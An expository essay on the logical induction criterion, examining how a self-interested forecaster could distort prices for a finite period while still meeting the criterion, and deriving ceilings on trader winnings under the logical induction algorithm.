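# What guarantees of unexploitability by traders leave open in finite time when the forecaster is strategic

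## What does it mean for a forecaster to be unexploitable by traders?

If we read probabilities as prices, a forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 40% offers to buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such bets to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose the forecaster also prices "no rain tomorrow" at 40 cents. A bettor can then buy both tickets for 80 cents and collect $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the central theorem, that anyone whose prices break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book.

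This standard works poorly for mathematical claims. The claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, is either certainly true or certainly false, so the laws of probability allow only 100% or 0%. A bettor who has worked out the digit can take money without risk from anyone who says 10%, yet 10% is a sensible forecast before doing the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard for forecasters who cannot compute everything. It still tests forecasters with bets, but it restricts who can bet against them and counts only winnings that grow without limit as a failure by the forecaster.

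### Prices, published truths and plausible worlds

The forecaster sets prices in a market that opens once a day, forever. Each day it posts a price between $0 and $1 for every claim that some formal language can express, and it must buy or sell as many shares as a trader orders at that price. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Prices may change from day to day in any way that a computer program could produce.

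A process runs alongside the market and publishes a list of truths, which grows day by day and never loses an entry. In the standard example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The construction also works for facts outside mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that the published facts could be the bits of a webcam image, and for a financial forecaster they could be closing prices.

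A share whose claim is still open has no settled value, so the framework uses its value in each plausible world. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every claim. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with the list published so far and follows the meanings of logical words such as "and", "or" and "not". This check is deliberately crude, because no forecaster with limited computing power can check whether a world agrees with every consequence of the axioms. A world in which "1+1=2" is false stays plausible until the list rules it out, as does one in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and a 9.

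### Traders

A trader is a rule that specifies how many shares of which claims to buy or sell each day, given the day and all prices up to and including that day's. The cost of the trades comes out of the trader's cash. A trader can make money without predicting whether any claim is true. One trader in the 2016 paper only compares the price of a claim with the price of its double negation, which must have the same truth value. If the claim costs 40 cents and the double negation costs 45, the gap is $0.05, so the trader buys 0.05 of a share of the claim and sells 0.05 of a share of the double negation. The payoffs of the two holdings cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps a quarter of a cent.

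In that example, the size of the order changes smoothly with the size of the gap. The framework requires every trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, which amounts to giving traders a slightly blurred view of prices. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit claims about the market itself. Suppose a claim is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise would profit at any price the forecaster could post. But if a trader's orders vary continuously, and it buys at low prices and sells at high ones, then at some price in between it does neither, and the forecaster can post that price.

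Traders also have limited computing power. An efficient trader is one whose orders for day n take a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This allows a method that needs n² steps, which is a million by day 1,000, but rules out one that needs 2ⁿ steps, which is already a 31-digit number by day 100. The cutoff is partly a convention. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework does not depend on it, and that a stricter definition of efficiency would allow less capable forecasters that need less computation. Unexploitability is therefore always relative to a class of traders, and a forecaster that is safe from one class may be exploitable by a larger one.

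### Exploitation

The 2016 paper introduces exploitation with an example in which a forecaster prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the proof appears on the published list on day 101, a date chosen here to simplify the arithmetic. Until then, the trader's position makes money in some plausible worlds and loses money in others.

| Day | Paid so far | Net worth where "1+1=2" is true | Net worth where it is false |
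|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | −$50.00 |
| 101 | $50.50 | +$50.50 | no such world remains plausible |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | +$500.00 | no such world remains plausible |

The largest loss in the table is $50, on day 100. From day 101 the trader gains 50 cents a day without risk, because each new share costs 50 cents and the forecaster owes $1 on it. These gains grow without limit. If the proof came later, the trader would have more money at risk but would still exploit the forecaster, as long as the proof arrived eventually.

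The definition generalises this pattern. Write Tₙ for the trader's order on day n, cash included, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value in world W of everything the trader holds and owes by then. The trader exploits the forecaster's prices, relative to the given process of publication, if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Garrabrant and colleagues call the members of this set plausible assessments of the trader's net worth, or plausible net worth for short. In their shorter account, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, put the same condition more loosely: the possible values of the trader's holdings become unboundedly high over time without becoming unboundedly low.

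A trader exploits the forecaster only if its plausible net worth has a lower bound and no upper bound. Suppose a trader buys one share a day, at 50 cents, of a claim that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. No published truth ever settles the claim, so after n days the trader is up n/2 dollars in some plausible worlds and down n/2 dollars in others. Its plausible net worth has no upper bound, but it has no lower bound either. The trader has only kept raising its stake on an open question, so it does not exploit the forecaster.

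A trader can also exploit a forecaster without any share ever paying out. The 2016 paper gives an example with two claims, neither of which is provable, although "at least one of the two is true" is provable. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the process publishes the combined claim, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, a profit of at least $5. A trader that could keep buying at those prices would exploit the forecaster without ever learning which claim was true.

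Under this definition, a trader can exploit a forecaster even when its profit is far from certain. Suppose the forecaster's price for some claim sinks towards zero although nothing on the list ever refutes the claim. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It spends at most $1 in total, so its worst plausible outcome is a loss of $1, while in the worlds where the claim is true the value of its holdings grows without limit. Those worlds always remain plausible, so the trader exploits the forecaster, even though it may never be paid anything.

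### The criterion

The logical induction criterion ("the criterion" from here on) requires that no efficient trader exploit the forecaster's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable forecaster can meet it for any process of publication. The classical condition excludes every set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss at its stated prices, however hard the set is to find, so only a forecaster that knows all logical truths can meet it. The criterion excludes only betting rules that an efficient trader could follow and whose winnings grow without limit while their losses stay bounded.

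"Logical Induction" proposes unexploitability by efficient traders as a description of good reasoning. The paper lists properties we would want in a reasoner who is unsure about mathematics, such as having probabilities that become consistent in the limit, picking up statistical patterns, and being well calibrated (claims given 70% should come true about 70% of the time). It then gives an algorithm built to meet just two items on the list, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proves that ten others follow.

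In one of these derivations, an efficient program writes down one new theorem each day, each much harder to prove than the last, and the forecaster keeps pricing the day's theorem at 90 cents or less. A trader buys a share, waits until the proof turns up, makes at least 10 cents, and buys again. It never has more than one share outstanding, so it never risks more than about $1, but its profits have no limit. A forecaster that meets the criterion must therefore eventually price these theorems near $1 on the day they appear, long before anyone has proved them.

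The market here is a figure of speech. "Logical Induction" describes a person behind the market who must honour the posted prices, but warns that the analogy is incomplete. It calls forecasters that meet the criterion logical inductors, says they are "not intended for practical use", and compares them to idealised theories of induction that no one could run. The reasoner it describes has no client and aims only to get its probabilities right.

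### A forecaster with something to gain

Most forecasters have clients, and some forecasters care what their clients do next. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, give the example of a financial analyst who earns a substantial commission when an investor buys a certain asset, so her forecasts may favour that asset. The motive can also be non-financial. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), a weather forecaster may want the mayor to hold a ceremony at a banquet hall because a relative owns it. From here on, a strategic forecaster is one that gains from the effects of its forecasts and will misreport if it benefits from doing so. Its distortion is the difference between the probability it states and the one it believes.

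An invented example shows what traders could do about it. The analyst believes the asset has a 50% chance of beating its rivals, but she says 60% because her client will then buy, which earns her $20. Now suppose she must also buy shares at the price her forecast implies, with real money. A trader who shares her private belief will sell her shares for 60 cents that both of them think are worth 50, so she expects to lose 10 cents on each. If traders sell her 50 shares, the lie costs her $5 and she is still $15 ahead. At 200 shares she breaks even, and beyond that she would do better to be honest. Traders therefore deter the lie only if they are able and willing to stake enough against her while the false price stands.

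We could therefore make the criterion a condition for believing the analyst. Formally, nothing prevents this, because the definition involves only prices, published truths and traders, not beliefs or motives, and so applies equally to interested and disinterested forecasters. For the same reason, the criterion cannot identify a distortion as such; it measures only what traders could earn from the prices. Jain and Perchet impose a different standard in a similar way, requiring their expert to pass a calibration test before the decision-maker will act on her word.

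An unexploitability criterion has to guarantee more when it is imposed as a standard on an interested party than when it only describes good reasoning. As a description, it is adequate if whoever meets it reasons well in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold either in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon. A reasoner with no stake has no reason to look for what the criterion fails to forbid, but an analyst on commission does. Her client also has to make decisions on particular days, and a bad forecast on day 30 may ruin him whatever the prices do in the long run. He therefore needs to judge the standard by how badly a forecaster that satisfies it could perform while he relies on it.

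Such a forecaster might try three strategies. It could distort its forecasts at the start, while it collects its commissions, and forecast honestly from then on. It could arrange for the traders who would correct its prices to be unable to keep betting without exceeding their budgets (a trader's budget is the largest loss it may suffer in any plausible world). Or it could place its distortions on days and claims where no efficient trader can tell in advance which way to bet.

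## Does the criterion restrict what a forecaster says in any finite period?

No, a forecaster can post any prices for 1,000 days, or a million, and still meet the criterion if its later prices are good enough. So an analyst who distorts her forecasts while she collects commissions, and forecasts honestly afterwards, does not violate the criterion. This follows from a short lemma, closure under finite perturbations, in the appendix to the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues.

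### Changing prices on finitely many days

By the lemma, if two computable price histories for the same process of publication agree on all but finitely many days, either both meet the criterion or neither does.

To see why, suppose an honest and a distorted price history agree from day 1,001 onwards, and some efficient trader exploits the distorted prices. We want to build a second efficient trader that exploits the honest prices by placing the same orders. Following the same rule may not produce the same orders, because a trader's orders may depend on old prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that looks up a claim's price on day 1 and buys that many shares every day. If that price was 60 cents in one history and 50 cents in the other, the trader buys 0.6 shares a day in the first and 0.5 in the second, forever.

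The solution is to give the second trader a table of the distorted prices for the first 1,000 days. The second trader follows the first trader's rule, but wherever the rule refers to a price from that period, it uses the price in the table instead of the market price. The table has a fixed length, so looking up prices in it doesn't make the trader inefficient. The two traders now place identical orders every day.

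The two traders buy and sell the same shares throughout, at different prices for the first 1,000 days and at identical prices after that. Let s be the number of shares in an early order (negative for a sale), q the distorted price and p the honest one. The order leaves the second trader better off than the first by s(q − p), and these differences add up to C, which may be negative. C is the same in every plausible world because both traders hold the same shares. After day 1,000 it stops changing, so the second trader's plausible net worth is the first trader's plus C. Adding a constant cannot create an upper bound or remove a lower one, and plausible net worth takes only a bounded range of values in the first 1,000 days. The second trader therefore exploits the honest prices.

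So if no efficient trader can exploit the honest prices, none can exploit the distorted ones. Swapping the two histories in the same argument proves the other half of the lemma.

The lemma covers distortions of any size over any finite number of days, but its proof requires a finite table. The table is finite if each day's prices form a finite list, with every other claim priced at zero. The logical induction algorithm (LIA), which Garrabrant and colleagues construct and prove to meet the criterion, posts its prices in this form. The table is also finite if the forecaster alters only finitely many prices on each affected day, because the second trader can read the others from the market. A forecaster that altered infinitely many prices in one day would need a further argument, but no real analyst could do this.

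### A thousand days of distortion

Suppose the analyst from the earlier example runs LIA in private. For the first 1,000 days she publishes its prices but adds 10 cents to the price of the claim that favours her asset, and from day 1,001 she publishes them unaltered. If her client makes one purchase a day and she earns $20 on each, she collects $20,000 over the first 1,000 days. Her published prices differ from LIA's only on those days, so by the lemma they meet the criterion.

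Traders could make a lot of money in the meantime. A trader that sells the forecaster one share a day at 60 cents instead of 50 is $100 better off after 1,000 days than at honest prices. A trader that sells her 10,000 shares a day is $1 million better off. If the money were real, the second trader might well deter her. But the criterion does not require any trader to have that much money, and it treats a loss of $1 million the same as a loss of $100, because both are finite.

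She could go much further than 10 cents. She could price "1+1=2" at zero for years after its proof appears on the published list. She could price a claim and its denial at $1 each, so that anyone who sold her both would collect $2 and owe $1. On any finite number of days, all of this is compatible with the criterion. She can also put off becoming honest. If on day 1,000 she decides to continue until day 2,000, the lemma applies just as well to 2,000 days, and any client will stop listening after finitely many. (Distortions that recur forever are a different matter, because traders then have unlimited time to profit from them.)

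This tolerance is useful when the forecaster is disinterested. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) lists the lemma among its results on non-dogmatism, the requirement that a reasoner should not hold extreme beliefs without proof. A reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of 0, however strong the evidence, but a forecaster that meets the criterion can post 0 by mistake for a long time and still recover. The paper also uses the lemma in a proof about conditional probabilities, to replace the prices on finitely many problematic days. But the criterion takes no account of beliefs, so it also allows a forecaster to lie for a finite period early on.

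### What a finite record can show

An auditor who has all of the analyst's prices and every published truth up to day 1,000 still cannot tell whether the analyst meets the criterion, because any finite record has one continuation that meets it and another that violates it.

The first continuation follows the record with LIA's prices from day 1,001, and it meets the criterion because it differs from LIA's own history on at most 1,000 days. The second prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day from day 1,001. A trader that starts buying that day, or once the proof is published if that is later, exploits the forecaster as before, whatever happened in the first 1,000 days.

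| Days 1 to 1,000 | From day 1,001 | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| LIA's prices | LIA's prices | Yes |
| LIA's prices | "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever | No |
| LIA's prices, with 10 cents added to one claim | LIA's prices | Yes |
| LIA's prices, with 10 cents added to one claim | "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever | No |

An auditor who says on day 1,000 that the forecaster does or does not meet the criterion could be wrong. More computing power or waiting until day 1,000,000 would not change this. The auditor might still think some continuations of her forecasts are more likely than others, but he would be relying on what he knows about forecasters, not on the criterion. If a contract required the forecaster to meet the criterion, her client could never show that she had broken it.

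The auditor could ask to see the forecaster's program instead of its record. This works in particular cases, since Garrabrant and colleagues prove that LIA meets the criterion by analysing how it sets prices, but it cannot work in general. For any computer program M, one can build a forecaster that posts LIA's prices while M runs but prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever once M has stopped. This forecaster meets the criterion exactly if M never stops, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide that for every M. Even a proof that a forecaster meets the criterion would give the client little reassurance, because the proof for LIA, followed by the lemma, shows that LIA with 10 cents added to its prices for 1,000 days meets it too.

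### Waiting until the forecasts can be trusted

An auditor might want a program to calculate how long he should wait. Given a claim and a tolerance, say 1 cent, it would return a deadline. If the claim is provable, its price must stay within the tolerance of $1 on every day after the deadline. Proposition 5.5.1 of the 2016 paper shows that, for any forecaster that meets the criterion, no program can calculate such deadlines for all claims. The result requires only that the axioms be strong enough to describe computations, as those of Peano arithmetic are.

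The proof is by contradiction. If a program could calculate the deadlines, it could be used to decide whether any given claim is provable, which no program can do. The method would run two searches side by side. One goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of the claim. The other goes through the forecaster's future prices at ever smaller tolerances, looking for a day past the deadline on which the price is still too low.

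If the claim is provable, the first search finds a proof and the second finds nothing. If the claim is not provable, its price cannot approach $1. Otherwise a trader could exploit the forecaster by selling shares and risking less and less on each one, just as the earlier trader did by buying a claim whose price was sinking towards zero. The price therefore settles below $1, and the second search finds a missed deadline. One of the two searches always finishes, and which one finishes shows whether the claim is provable. No program can determine that for every claim, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

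The auditor can't solve this by setting later deadlines. Any date after a correct deadline is also a correct deadline, so a computable rule whose dates were always late enough would be the rule that the proposition excludes. If he waits 2ⁿ days for a claim of n symbols, or any longer time that a program could compute, then at some tolerance some provable claim will still be underpriced when the time is up.

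The proposition excludes a general rule, but for each provable claim and each tolerance there is still some day after which the price is right to within that tolerance. It also doesn't apply to claims that the published list is certain to settle by a known date, because anyone can decide those by waiting. Most of an analyst's forecasts are of this kind. For example, whether an asset has beaten its rivals by December is public knowledge in January, and the proposition allows a forecaster to price every such claim correctly from then on.

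The lemma is worse for this auditor than the proposition, which rules out only deadlines that a program could calculate for a given forecaster. The lemma shows that no deadline, computable or not, holds for every forecaster that meets the criterion, even for a claim as easy as "1+1=2". Whatever day the auditor names, some forecaster prices the claim at 50 cents until the day after and still meets the criterion. An honest forecaster may be slow because mathematics is hard, but a strategic one can also be slow about easy claims, because the criterion sets no deadlines.

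### The dispute over rates

An early argument about the 2016 paper centred on the absence of dates. In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong that drew several replies, a critic who goes by Rob objected that the definition of exploitation depends only on whether a trader can make unlimited profits, and discards all information about how quickly the forecaster closes the gap that the trader was using.

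It follows, he argued, that the paper's guarantees hold only trader by trader. For each trader there is a day by which the forecaster has dealt with it to within a given tolerance, but there may be no day by which it has dealt with them all. In mathematical terms, the guarantees are pointwise but not necessarily uniform. LIA, for example, works through an infinite list of traders and takes one more into account each day, so on any given day it has considered only finitely many of them. Rob pointed out that if someone altered LIA to stop adding traders after some unreachably large number, every guarantee that rests on the criterion would be lost, but nobody alive would ever see a different price. He compared two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method and trying all fractions in an arbitrary order both eventually get as close to the answer as one likes, but only Newton's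 method is useful.

A commenter called Alex argued from computability. In Alex's view, long-run results are encouraging when good short-run results usually come with them, but here one kind of short-run result is provably impossible. No program can compute how long to run a logical inductor before its price for a claim is within, say, 25 cents of its final value. If one could, we could sort all claims by whether the price at that point was above 50 cents. A claim above that line would have a final price above 25 cents, so it could not be refutable, and a claim at or below it would have a final price of at most 75 cents, so it could not be provable. The sorting would thus separate the provable claims from the refutable ones, which no program can do. Alex granted that the paper also has subtler results, about patterns that prices follow long before they settle, but noted that these too hold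 only "eventually".

Vanessa Kosoy, who had written a related paper on forecasting, defended the criterion by replying that no learner can have uniform rates. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until some late day, nobody can tell them apart before then, so a Bayesian, a statistician and a human brain all take longer to learn some patterns than others. She also argued that long-run results should come first. Much of theoretical computer science consists of them, and Blackwell and Dubins's well-known theorem that Bayesians' opinions converge as evidence comes in gives no rates either. In her view, the 2016 paper proves that a forecaster with certain desirable properties can exist, and later work can supply the rates.

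Another commenter thought that trader-by-trader guarantees were the most one could ask for. A single efficient trader can enforce many patterns at once, so a forecaster that it can no longer exploit already respects those patterns. But a uniform guarantee would have to cover traders whose programs contain facts the forecaster can't compute quickly. If the forecaster prices a true claim at 1 cent, a trader with the answer built in can multiply its money by 100. New cases like this keep arising however long the forecaster has been learning.

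### When the delay is deliberate

Kosoy is right that some delay is unavoidable, including for a strategic forecaster, but the argument applies only to delay that comes from not knowing. The analyst already believes 50% when she says 60%, so she could report 50% without learning anything more. Her client needs protection against the gap between what she knows and what she says, and no theorem about indistinguishable hypotheses shows that such protection is impossible. Similarly, the argument about traders with special knowledge shows that no forecaster can be safe from traders who know more than it does, but a trader who knows only what the analyst knows can profit from her lie.

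The reply that long-run results come first is a reasonable defence of a research paper, but it gives much less reassurance to someone who has to rely on a forecaster now. Expecting a method with a long-run guarantee to also do well in the short run assumes that nobody picked its early behaviour to be bad. Kosoy's analogy was with neural networks, where the theory covers an ideal procedure that nobody can run, and a cruder one works well for reasons that nobody fully understands. One can hope for similar luck with a disinterested algorithm. But by the lemma, the criterion allows any early behaviour, so a strategic forecaster chooses whichever best serves its interests.

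Whoever runs LIA can influence its early prices by choosing the order of its list of traders. The 2016 paper requires only that every efficient trader appear somewhere on the list, and the trader in place k makes no trades before day k. In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, Rob worried about "adversarial" orderings that fill the early places with nonsensical traders, and Kosoy answered that one would naturally put simple traders first, because simple patterns tend to matter more. But an analyst who ran LIA herself could give the first 1,000 places to traders that buy shares in her favoured claim whenever they cost less than 60 cents, and put any trader inclined to sell after them. Only her chosen traders would influence prices for the first 1,000 days, and she would still be running LIA as the 2016 paper describes it.

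Alex's argument matters less here than it did in the original dispute. Kosoy replied that she cared more about forecasting than formal logic, which is a fair answer for claims with a settlement date, since they involve no uncomputable wait. But one commenter objected that the problem with pointwise convergence is, if anything, more serious for forecasting. That seems right when the forecaster is strategic, because the lemma applies to tomorrow's closing price as well as to theorems.

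### Changing the definition of exploitation

Some later discussion has asked whether the criterion is too strict, and one example shows how oddly its demands are spread over time. In the example, a forecaster never changes its prices on an infinite series of coin tosses whose results nobody ever publishes. The first ten tosses have 1,024 possible results, so if the prices are consistent, a share in at least one of these results costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. (Inconsistent prices are even easier to exploit.) A trader can work through all the possible results for one toss, then for two, and so on. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends up to $1 on the next result.

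Since prices never change, the trader always gets its money back, and it is never down by more than $1. But when it reaches the cheapest result for ten tosses, it can hold 1,024 shares, which are worth $1,024 in some plausible world. With 20 tosses, the shares are worth over $1 million. The trader therefore exploits the forecaster, even if the fixed prices are the ones a logical inductor approaches in the long run. So a forecaster that posted ideal final probabilities on day 1 and never changed them would fail the criterion, even though one that lied for 1,000 days can meet it.

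One suggested remedy is to count a trader as an exploiter only if its winnings are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. Another is to require that its net worth tend to infinity, not just reach a new peak now and then. A third is to judge the forecasting method, which would have to meet the criterion whatever truths are published. None of these changes restricts early distortion any further. In the proof of the lemma, changing the forecasts on finitely many days shifts a trader's later net worth by a fixed amount. That shift cannot affect whether net worth tends to infinity, or in how many worlds it grows without limit. And if a method meets the criterion for every process of publication, it still does after 10 cents is added to its prices for 1,000 days, because the lemma applies to each process separately.

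Any standard that only rules out unlimited winnings also leaves a forecaster unrestricted in any finite period. To restrict a finite period, the standard must include a number, such as the most that a given trader can win. Kosoy stated such a limit in the LessWrong thread for forecasters built much like LIA.

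## How much can a trader win by a given day under the known algorithm?

If a forecaster takes its prices from LIA, each trader's winnings stay below a fixed dollar limit on every day. LIA works through a list of all efficient traders. The kth trader on the list, betting with a budget of b dollars, has net winnings of less than 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars in every plausible world. For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. The criterion alone gives no such figure, because it requires only that some limit exist for each trader whose losses are bounded.

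Garrabrant and colleagues never write out the formula, but it follows from two lemmas they use to prove that LIA meets the criterion. A commenter under *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* noticed this and added that one only has to combine the paper's proofs with each trader's starting money.

### How LIA arrives at a price

LIA has two main parts. TradingFirm merges the traders on the list into one combined trader, and MarketMaker searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Unlike any real dealer, MarketMaker can work out what the combined trader would buy or sell at every possible price before posting one.

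Suppose the combined trader orders 0.7 − p shares of a single claim when the price is p dollars, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. MarketMaker needs a price that stays the same when the number of shares ordered at that price is added to it and the result is cut off at $0 and $1. At 50 cents the order is 0.2 shares, so this adjustment moves the price up to 70 cents. At 70 cents the trader orders nothing, so the price stays the same. A trader that buys at every price pushes the price up to $1, where its shares can no longer make money, and one that sells at every price pushes it down to $0.

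With many claims, the trader's order for one may depend on the price of another. If orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem still guarantees that the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) calls these the trader's "fair prices", at which the trader mostly abstains from betting.

The exact prices may not be expressible as fractions, so on day n MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever claims turn out to be true. The search always ends because any prices close enough to the exact ones meet this limit. The program can check every combination of true and false because an order mentions only finitely many claims. The combined trader can gain up to 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, so its total gain stays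 below $1 however long the market runs.

TradingFirm has to combine an infinite list of traders into one. Each entry on Garrabrant and colleagues' list pairs a program with a time limit that grows as a polynomial in n. If the program produces a valid order within its limit, TradingFirm uses that order. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears on the list.

No one can tell in advance how much a trader will need to risk, so TradingFirm runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A separate rule shrinks or cancels any order that could take a copy beyond its budget. TradingFirm multiplies each order from the copy of trader k with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ and adds up the results. It ignores trader k before day k, so on day n it runs only n traders.

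When two traders disagree about a claim, their weights determine how much each one influences the price. Suppose that at price p, an optimist orders 0.6 − p shares and a pessimist orders 0.5 − p, both well within their budgets. The copies of trader k have a combined weight of 1/2ᵏ, so if the optimist is in place 1 and the pessimist in place 4, the optimist has eight times as much weight. If nobody else trades, MarketMaker posts a price of about 59 cents, where the optimist's weighted purchases match the pessimist's weighted sales. If the two swap places, the price is about 51 cents. In both cases the forecaster takes almost no position, and what one trader wins comes from the other.

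### Where the ceiling comes from

The traders bet against each other, so each can win only what the others lose, plus less than $1 from MarketMaker's rounding. Trader k with budget b can lose at most b dollars, which is b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars after weighting. These possible losses add up to $2 over all traders and budgets.

The weighted budgets are like a pot of money that starts with $2 and never reaches $3. No trader's share of the pot can fall below zero, so no share can reach $3. For trader k with budget b, $3 after weighting is 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars before weighting, which gives the ceiling.

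The same argument takes two lines in symbols. Let w be the trader's winnings in some world that is plausible on the day in question. The combined trader holds the trader's weighted winnings less whatever the others have lost, and MarketMaker keeps the total below $1:

w/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ − 2 < 1

w < 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ

The 2 comes from Lemma 5.3.3 of the 2016 paper, and the 1 comes from Lemma 5.1.3. The ceiling covers open positions as well as cash, because plausible net worth includes both. But it applies only to winnings from day k onwards. For example, TradingFirm ignores the trader in place 1,000 for the first 999 days, and anything that trader could have won from the forecaster in that time is on top of the ceiling. If a trader risks more than its budget allows, the ceiling applies to the restricted copy that TradingFirm runs, so bounding the trader's own winnings requires a copy with a larger budget.

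### Kosoy's inequality

In the LessWrong thread, Kosoy gave a more general version, for a forecaster that sets its prices against a combined trader as LIA does but may use other weights. Let ξ(j) be the weight of trader j and ζ(c) the weight of budget c, where each set of weights adds up to 1. If trader k's plausible net worth stays above −b dollars through day m, its winnings up to that day are at most

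[ Σ ξ(j) · ζ(c) · c ] / [ ξ(k) · Σ ζ(c) ]

The sum on top runs over all traders j and all budgets c. The sum below runs only over budgets c greater than b.

The numerator is the average budget, which is the most that all the traders together can lose after weighting. It has to be finite, so very large budgets must have very small weights. In the denominator, ξ(k) is the trader's own weight, and halving it doubles the ceiling. The remaining sum is the weight given to budgets larger than b. If the trader never loses b dollars, its copies with those budgets all place the same orders as the trader itself, so their weights add up. Day m can be any day, and losses after it don't change the ceiling on what the trader has won by then.

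With LIA's weights, the average budget is 2 and the terms below the line are 1/2ᵏ and 1/2ᵇ, which makes the ceiling 2·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, or about $4.2 million for place 20 and a budget of $1. The difference from 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ is due to rounding. Kosoy's forecaster doesn't have to write its prices as fractions, so it can post the exact ones, and the combined trader then gains nothing at all. (LIA's ceiling could also come down a little, since the derivation above counts only the copy with budget b. Counting the copies with larger budgets too would halve it.)

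The general form shows how much the ceiling depends on arbitrary choices. LIA halves the weight for each extra dollar of budget, so by Kosoy's inequality a trader in place 20 that needs $20 has a ceiling of about $2.2 trillion. If budget c instead had the weight 4/(c(c+1)(c+2)), the weights would still add up to 1 and the average budget would still be $2, but the weights would shrink far more slowly. The ceiling would then be 2ᵏ(b+1)(b+2), or about $484 million for the same trader. The proof that LIA meets the criterion gives no reason to prefer either choice.

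### From dollars to mistakes

Kosoy described the inequality as something like a limit on the number of mistakes, comparable to standard guarantees in online learning (the study of algorithms that predict and learn one case at a time). To convert a limit on winnings into a limit on mistakes, we need to know how quickly a trader profiting from bad prices would reach the ceiling, which depends mostly on whether it reinvests its winnings.

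The trader described earlier buys newly written theorems at 90 cents and collects $1 when a proof appears. If it is in place 20 with a budget of $1, buys one share at a time, and each proof appears in time for the next day's purchase, it wins 10 cents a day. At that rate, it reaches its ceiling of $6.3 million after 63 million days, or about 172,000 years. Until then, the ceiling on this trader does not prevent the forecaster from pricing every one of these theorems at 90 cents.

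Suppose instead that the trader buys as many shares as it has dollars. With $1 it buys one share, as before. With $1.10 it buys 1.1 shares, so its money grows by 10% with each theorem. It would pass the ceiling on the 165th. LIA can therefore price at most 164 of these theorems at 90 cents or less after the trader starts, however long the market runs. The previous trader looks for the same mistake and starts with the same purchase, but it could not pass the ceiling within a human lifetime.

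Uncertain events take longer, because the trader sometimes loses. Suppose the forecaster keeps giving 50% to events that happen 60% of the time. The trader stakes a fifth of its money on each event happening and waits for the result before it bets again. A win multiplies its money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so ten events with six wins multiply it by about 1.22. If exactly 60% of the events happen, the trader turns $1 into $6.3 million after about 780 resolved questions. Ordinary luck could easily raise or lower that number by a few hundred. A trader that sells on the same principle to the analyst who says 60% when the true chance is 50% needs about 770.

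The table gives the ceilings for other places on the list, all with a budget of $1. The last column uses the assumptions about 50% forecasts of 60% events.

| Place on the list | Ceiling on winnings | Days to reach it at 10 cents a day | Questions to reach it when reinvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 120 | about 120 |
| 10 | $6,144 | 61,440 | about 430 |
| 20 | $6.3 million | 63 million | about 780 |
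| 30 | $6.4 billion | 64 billion | about 1,120 |

Each step down the list doubles the ceiling, but the trader that reinvests needs only about 34 more questions to reach it. So a guarantee of $6.3 million is more reasonable than it looks, at least when questions resolve quickly. If each question takes a year to resolve and the trader bets on one at a time, it needs 780 years to get through 780 questions.

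A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't determine when they happen. The forecaster could price everything well for a million days and then make its 780 mistakes in a row. A client who consults it on day 30 can't tell whether that day's forecast is one of the mistakes. The commenter who thought trader-by-trader guarantees were the most one could ask for made the same distinction, and considered a limit on the number of mistakes reasonable to want even if their timing is left open.

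### Why the order of the list matters

Place 20 is a generous assumption. Suppose whoever runs LIA lists all programs from shortest to longest. There are about a million strings of fewer than 20 bits, so a trader that takes 20 bits to describe, including its time limit, is at about place 1,050,000. With a $1 budget, its ceiling is then a dollar amount with more than 315,000 digits. The trader that reinvests would need about 36 million questions to reach it, and TradingFirm would ignore that trader for about the first 2,900 years.

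Kosoy suggested in the thread that a trader whose program is L bits long should have a weight of 1/2ᴸ. These weights must not add up to more than 1, which they would if every string of bits counted as a program. The usual solution is to use a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The 20-bit trader then has the same weight as the trader in place 20 in LIA's original scheme, and its ceiling is again about $6.3 million.

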